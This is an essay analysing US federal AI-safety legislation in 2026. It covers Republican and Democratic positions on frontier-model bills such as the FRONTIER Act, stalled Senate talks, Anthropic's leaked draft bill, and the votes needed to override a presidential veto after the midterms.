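In September 2026, Amodei published a call to "pace the frontier", or slow the race to build more powerful models. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were also calling for restraint. The "doomer" label, an insult meant for fringe activists, would now have to apply to industry leaders too.

Trump still dismissed the warnings, blaming them on "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Some of his allies instead relied on the other accusation from 2023, regulatory capture. David Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the point, though he also wanted a summit with Trump and the company heads to agree on a common approach to safety.

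Sacks's reply has some force, because a company that believes its own warning can act on it without waiting for Congress. But a company that slows down alone may only let a competitor take the lead. The argument was now about who should slow down and whether to trust the companies. An opponent can make that case without calling anyone a doomer, and the case works better against company heads than against activists who have nothing to sell.

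Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, reacted very differently from Trump. He said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. This went further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, none of which requires a developer to slow down. Rogers said it about seven weeks before an election in a swing state, so he presumably didn't expect Republican voters to find the position ridiculous.

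Rogers's decision to cite Anthropic also suggests that the White House's attacks on the company a year earlier had not destroyed its credibility with Republicans. He is only one Republican, and he may have been responding to public unease about AI. Still, his statement shows that a Trump ally could repeat the warning despite the doomer label and the state laws' Democratic origins.

For advocates, help from company heads has the same drawback that Bores discovered in Manhattan. Amodei's warning sounds less like a small movement's obsession and more like a large company's business strategy. Rogers accepted it on Amodei's authority, while Sacks rejected it because of Amodei's interests.

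Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed in November. Republican Senate candidates also lost in Iowa, Maine and Kansas that night, so his defeat is no better than Wiener's victory as evidence of how much warning about AI hurts candidates.

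## What the costs did to the prospects of a federal law

As a candidate, Mike Rogers could call for slower AI development without having to vote on it, but Republicans already in Congress had bills on catastrophic risk to support or reject in 2026. If the state campaigns had made the subject a Democratic one, Republican sponsors should have been hard to find, and Republicans once open to such rules should have backed away and mentioned California, New York or "doomers" in their objections.

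The costs of the state campaigns mostly didn't drive Republicans away from federal legislation. Republicans sponsored or negotiated several bills, and when the bills stalled, it was often partly because Democrats wanted stronger ones. But Congress had passed none of them by early December, and President Trump opposed new restrictions. If he vetoed a bill, losing even a few Republican votes could decide whether Congress overrode him.

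### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had opposed SB 1047, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page proposal meant to gather comments before the two introduced a bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

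Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Its main requirements are model cards (short documents describing a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The requirements depend on the developer's size, and Franklin stressed that they were aimed at only a handful of companies.

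Much of the FRONTIER Act resembles state law. Large developers would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). California used both terms in SB 53. The Act's independent audits resemble those in the Illinois bill, which had passed that state's legislature just before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. Obernolte could sponsor the Act without changing his mind about SB 1047, because it is much closer to the milder state laws that followed. But he evidently didn't think those laws' Democratic origins had ruined the idea for Republicans.

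The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which would presumably suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted. Roll Call reports that this made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, although Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. By mid-September the bill did not have enough support to move toward a vote.

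The state victories may therefore have made a federal bill harder to pass by giving Democrats laws they did not want to lose. The state strategy would then have lost the bill Democratic votes, some of which a stronger federal standard could win back. This is a different problem from AI safety becoming identified with one party.

### The Senate bill that stalled

John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, spent September negotiating another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It built on a bill the two had moved through committee in the previous Congress, before any state had a frontier AI law. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium on state AI laws, was also working on the new bill.

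In *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026), Thune said the bill would require companies to report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to deal with them. Testing before release would be voluntary. This is roughly the approach of SB 53.

Other accounts describe a much stronger proposal. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said negotiators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government would also have been able to block unsafe models, and that federal law would have overridden state AI laws.

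SB 1047 had contained versions of both ideas, and Wiener had to drop them to get a law passed in California. Two years later, senators from both parties were discussing them in a Republican-controlled Senate. The negotiators had not agreed on them, though, and the reports don't show which party wanted them.

Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill went from promising to stalled in under three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already raised concerns in public (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By September 16, the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and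 Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Cruz and Klobuchar had confirmed there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

Thune told Kight that two Democratic demands were obstacles to a federal law. Democrats wanted to make the testing mandatory, and Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write rules. Thune worried that this would give the executive branch too much power. This is one negotiator's account of the other side, but Cantwell's statements are consistent with it. Roll Call reports that she opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

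The Republicans in these talks were willing to regulate catastrophic risk but wanted weaker rules than the Democrats did, which is a normal disagreement between the parties. Cruz had another motive, since a federal bill could override state laws and give him much of what he had failed to get from the moratorium. So his participation is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than Thune's, because Thune had worked on the subject before the state laws existed.

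### Anthropic's leaked draft

The third proposal came from a company, Anthropic, which had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. Politico published the bill on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

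Even a limited power to block a model would go further than the state laws. But the condition is hard to meet, because an official who suspects that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may have no evidence that anyone is about to use it that way.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The company had already said it preferred a federal standard, but the leak still gave a new example to people who suspect that Anthropic supports regulation only on its own terms. Safety advocates made the complaint this time, and David Sacks had made a similar one from the opposite side a year earlier.

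### What Republicans objected to

The Republican leaders whom Roll Call quoted in September did not mention California or New York. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. He also said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its "edge to China". Few Republicans had proposed a moratorium, and none of the bills Obernolte or Thune was working on would have imposed one.

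John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short time left before the election and to other priorities. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a "hoax" but wanted the industry to write standards first, and Congress could then make some of them law. Thune's objection was about federal power. The cost to companies, a common Republican complaint about regulation, hardly came up.

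Trump's own objections were broader. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He didn't blame Democratic states for the conspiracy in these remarks.

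However, "hoax" is close to the "doomer" charge, and so is Thune's complaint to Kight that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering". This is better evidence for the reputational argument than for the partisan one. But Thune also said in the same interview, "I do think that the threats are real", and he was still trying to pass a bill. He could dislike how some advocates talked and still agree with part of what they wanted.

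The best evidence that the old attacks on advocates reached Washington comes from a critic of the industry. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of posts, after a widely shared resignation, accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes, or of helping OpenAI and Anthropic entrench their power. Johnston says that several politicians and even the White House had accepted such arguments, and that industry insiders and political groups were promoting them. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk and deserve some skepticism.

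These accusations closely resemble the attacks on SB 1047's donors in 2024, and the state fights may have given people practice at making them. But a new warning from inside the industry prompted the September accusations, which mostly targeted former employees, national organizations and public figures. Opponents would have had a reason to attack them even if Scott Wiener had never written a bill.

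### Republican concern from outside the state campaigns

That September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was investigating what he called AI's "existential risk," according to Basu. The phrase is more alarming than anything in the state laws, and Wiener had carefully avoided it when defending SB 1047. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

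Their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and assess dangers including loss of control. It is quite different from the state laws, which leave most testing to companies. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". This let a Republican ask for binding rules without criticizing Trump.

Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, sponsored a bill even closer to the most disputed parts of SB 1047. His bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. California's Democrats had left SB 1047's similar shutdown requirement out of SB 53. Moran may have reached the idea independently, but the fight in Sacramento did not keep a Texas Republican from sponsoring it.

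The administration was also doing more about frontier models than its public statements suggested. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the resulting system works like licensing.

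The administration forced a company to withdraw a model, a far heavier intervention than anything SB 53 allows, even though its own draft order had called SB 53's concerns "purely speculative". This suggests that Trump objected less to government control of AI companies than to control by Congress or the states. His claim that he already had enough power is consistent with this. If so, advocates could have avoided Democratic states entirely and still faced a president who preferred to make these decisions himself.

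Democrats had a separate concern about the administration's methods. The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. According to Roll Call, Trahan had said in September that her bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

In October the Super Intelligence Force, apparently part of the federal government, held its first meeting. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents. Much of this overlaps with SB 53, but that doesn't show that anyone copied California, since a government would obviously want to know about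 serious accidents.

Despite the prediction that Republican sponsors would disappear, the list in 2026 included the Senate majority leader and members from California, Florida, Missouri and Texas. There is also no clear case of a Republican who abandoned a federal bill because of the state laws. This does not rule out an effect on Republicans, since more of them might have joined Hawley and Moran without the state campaigns.

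A bill's sponsor still provides only one vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its September 15 policy lunch, even though the industry's warnings were front-page news at the time. Most Republicans in Congress had not had to choose between a safety bill and the president.

### How many Republicans a bill would need

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three seats were still undecided on December 2. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reports a recount in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and two runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including two held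 by senators from outside the party who caucus with it (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber can pass it anyway, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The table assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill.

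| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259–262 | None | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28 of 173 to 31 of 176 | 16–18% |

Even if most Republicans saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, that would matter little for getting a bill through Congress to Trump's desk. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, and in the Senate they need only four Republicans. Thune and Hawley would be two of them if they liked the text.

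A veto would change this, because supporters would then need the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans to override it. Votes in the states give a rough idea of how hard that would be. The next table shows what would happen if Republicans in Congress supported a bill at the same rate as Republican state legislators did, counting legislators who didn't vote as not supporting it. It uses the 173 House seats that Republicans have certainly won.

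| If Republicans voted as they did on | Share in support | Senators | Representatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly | 2 of 17 (12%) | 5 | 20 | Passes, but the veto stands |
| SB 53, California Assembly | 4 of 20 (20%) | 9 | 35 | Passes, but the veto stands in the Senate |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate | At least 12 of 19 (63%) | At least 28 | At least 109 | Passes over a veto |

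At the rate for SB 53, supporters would fall two senators short of overriding a veto. If the state campaigns permanently lost the cause even two or three Republican votes in the Senate, the loss would matter in an override vote. It would barely show in a poll and wouldn't stop a bill from passing the first time.

The state rates are probably too high to apply to Congress, since no legislator in California or Illinois was voting to overrule a president of their own party. Utah's Republicans supported Doug Fiefia's bill unanimously in committee, but a White House memo was enough to stop it. Members of Congress depend on Trump's goodwill at least as much as Utah's legislators do.

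Democrats may not all support a bill, and each one who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If five Democratic senators rejected a bill because it overrode state laws, supporters would need 9 Republicans to end a filibuster and 16 to override a veto. If the bill left state laws alone, it might lose Republicans like Cruz. The terms of preemption could therefore affect more votes than the reputation of the bill's supporters.

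If Trump were willing to sign a bill, four Republican senators would be enough. Thune told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and was reacting partly to public "paranoia and noise". Thune had spoken to Trump privately, but he also wanted to keep his own bill alive, so he had a reason to sound hopeful. Trump's public statements that month were much more hostile.

Republican voters probably wouldn't punish every member who broke with Trump on this. Hashim and colleagues cite a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain. But a senator can ignore a general worry among voters more easily than an angry president.

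### What the midterms changed

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) gave one of two sensible readings of the Democratic victory, judging that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The change in party control supports this judgment, because Republican leaders could stop a safety bill by never scheduling a vote. Four months ago, supporters needed Johnson's cooperation to get a vote, but from January they won't.

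Trahan writes that the White House tried to add its ban on state AI laws to a defense bill in 2025. She and other Democrats could likewise attach safety rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign, so that he could not veto the rules without losing the bill.

On the more pessimistic reading, a Democratic Congress will pass a Democratic bill, Trump will veto it, and most Republicans will vote to uphold the veto. Few members of Congress have so far had to take a recorded position on catastrophic risk. An override vote would put nearly all of them on record, with Trump on one side and the Democratic leadership on the other. That could divide the parties more than all the state fights combined. Before the election, Basu predicted that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable this year and probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress.

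Democrats' other plans make a veto more likely. ABC News describes a 100-day agenda of reversing Medicaid cuts, restoring health insurance subsidies and investigating Trump's finances, and says Jeffries has not ruled out impeachment. AI safety isn't among the priorities it lists. Trump may not want to give Democrats a success under those conditions, even on a subject where his position is less firm than it sounds. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI but says it is unclear what Democrats will do about it.

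Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act shows the choice Democrats face. She wants to give evaluators access inside the largest labs and require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model when its developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. The revised bill would be much stronger than the July version and closer to SB 1047. Trahan says the earlier requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress".

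She may be right that the policy is better, but the July bill had a Republican sponsor who described it as targeted and good for innovation, and she presents the new version as her own. She also writes that state guardrails have provided a "blueprint" for public trust, so an opponent could easily call the bill California's law for the whole country. That attack will be less convincing if Obernolte and Franklin continue to support the bill. Without their support, Democrats may get a stronger text that can pass Congress but can't survive a veto.

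Moran is making the case to Republicans. His essay *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely* was published alongside Trahan's in December, in Transformer's series on the 2028 election. The title addresses the argument that Trump and Johnson used most, that rules would help China, by treating safety as part of winning. A Republican can accept that without agreeing with anything that happened in Sacramento. Overriding a veto in the House would require at least 28 Republicans to find the argument persuasive enough to vote against Trump.
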